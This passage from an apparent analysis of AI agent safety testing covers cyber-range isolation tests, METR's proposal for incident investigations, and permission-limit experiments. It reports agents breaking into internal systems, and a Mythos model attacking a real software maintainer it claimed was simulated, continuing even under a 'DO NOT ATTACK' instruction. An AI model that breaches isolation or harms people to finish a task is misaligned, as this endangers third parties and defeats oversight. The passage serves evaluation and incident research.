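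If the institute had tested only Sol, the network would have looked secure. Using one model in all nine cells prevents differences in skill from being mistaken for differences in motive, but the result applies only to agents with about the same skill as that model. A company planning to upgrade its agent would have to repeat at least the hostile cells.

Zero Energy also had a configuration error that gave the agents access to internal systems that they should have had to work to reach, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. This happened even though a security company helped the institute build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The agents still had to do difficult work after that, but we can't tell from the results whether they would have got in from the intended starting point. The institute plans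 to run separate tests with agents starting outside and inside the network.

"Verified isolation" is therefore only as reliable as the people and tools that verified it. If an instructed agent gets through, the researchers have to find out whether it defeated real isolation or used a connection that everyone had missed. They shouldn't relabel the boundary as "not isolated" and keep the theory that isolation works, because then no result could refute the theory. Instead, they should count the run as a failure of the verification that operators would actually use, fix the gap, and restart that cell.

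It would also help to plant a few known gaps in some extra runs. The agent's failure to get into the ledger in the other runs is weak evidence that the boundary works if the agent never finds these gaps, but much stronger evidence if it finds nearly all of them.

A large developer could afford to run all nine cells. A successful run on Zero Energy cost a median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and took 15.4 hours. At that price, 9,540 runs would cost about $1.6 million, and the invoice reconciliation runs should be cheaper. But Zero Energy had no security staff responding to the agents, and adding realistic staff to thousands of runs would cost far more than the computing.

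### METR's proposal to investigate incidents

METR also wants evidence from real failures. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it proposes that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Investigators would ask what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, compared with the six days its investigators had at OpenAI.

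The strongest argument for the proposal is that it covers situations no researcher thought to stage. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in its analysis of Mythos Preview that the most concerning behaviour emerged only during monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review that preceded wider deployment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how aviation and healthcare record near-misses as well as accidents for similar reasons. The paper also explains that outsiders can't do this work from published reports, because those reports leave out an agent's written reasoning and browser history.

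Large-scale searches for incidents are feasible. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an earlier scan. The review found the four break-ins the company already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. That is useful evidence, though Claude was reviewing other Claude models' work and may have shared their blind spots.

Investigating motives is harder, but the follow-up on Mythos 5 suggests it can be worthwhile. During the institute's July incident, the model attacked a real maintainer of public software while stating that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was real, and let the model continue in a simulation. With 16 such changes, it kept attacking in every run they observed. When asked directly, it usually said that the attack would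 harm a real person. Even with a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A simple mistake about the maintainer therefore can't explain the behaviour. The researchers think the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it finish its task, which would make it resourceful, with very little regard for other people. They admit this is hard to analyse, and they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. They are sharing the transcripts with METR for independent review.

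Incident logs can't show how often incidents happen without the number of runs that went well. The 44 incidents in METR's Frontier Risk Report have the same problem. Incident logs also leave out most of what permission limits achieve. If a limit stops 999 attempts and one gets through, the log may contain only that one. Companies should also record refused requests and the total number of runs under each kind of boundary.

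Even then, comparing broad and narrow permissions would be misleading if companies gave the narrowest ones to the agents they trusted least. A company with two reasonable sets of permissions for the same job could instead assign them to its agents at random and compare the logs after a few months. This would test whether permission limits stop resourceful agents during real work, when they have less reason to suspect a test, but it wouldn't show whether the limits stop hostile agents.
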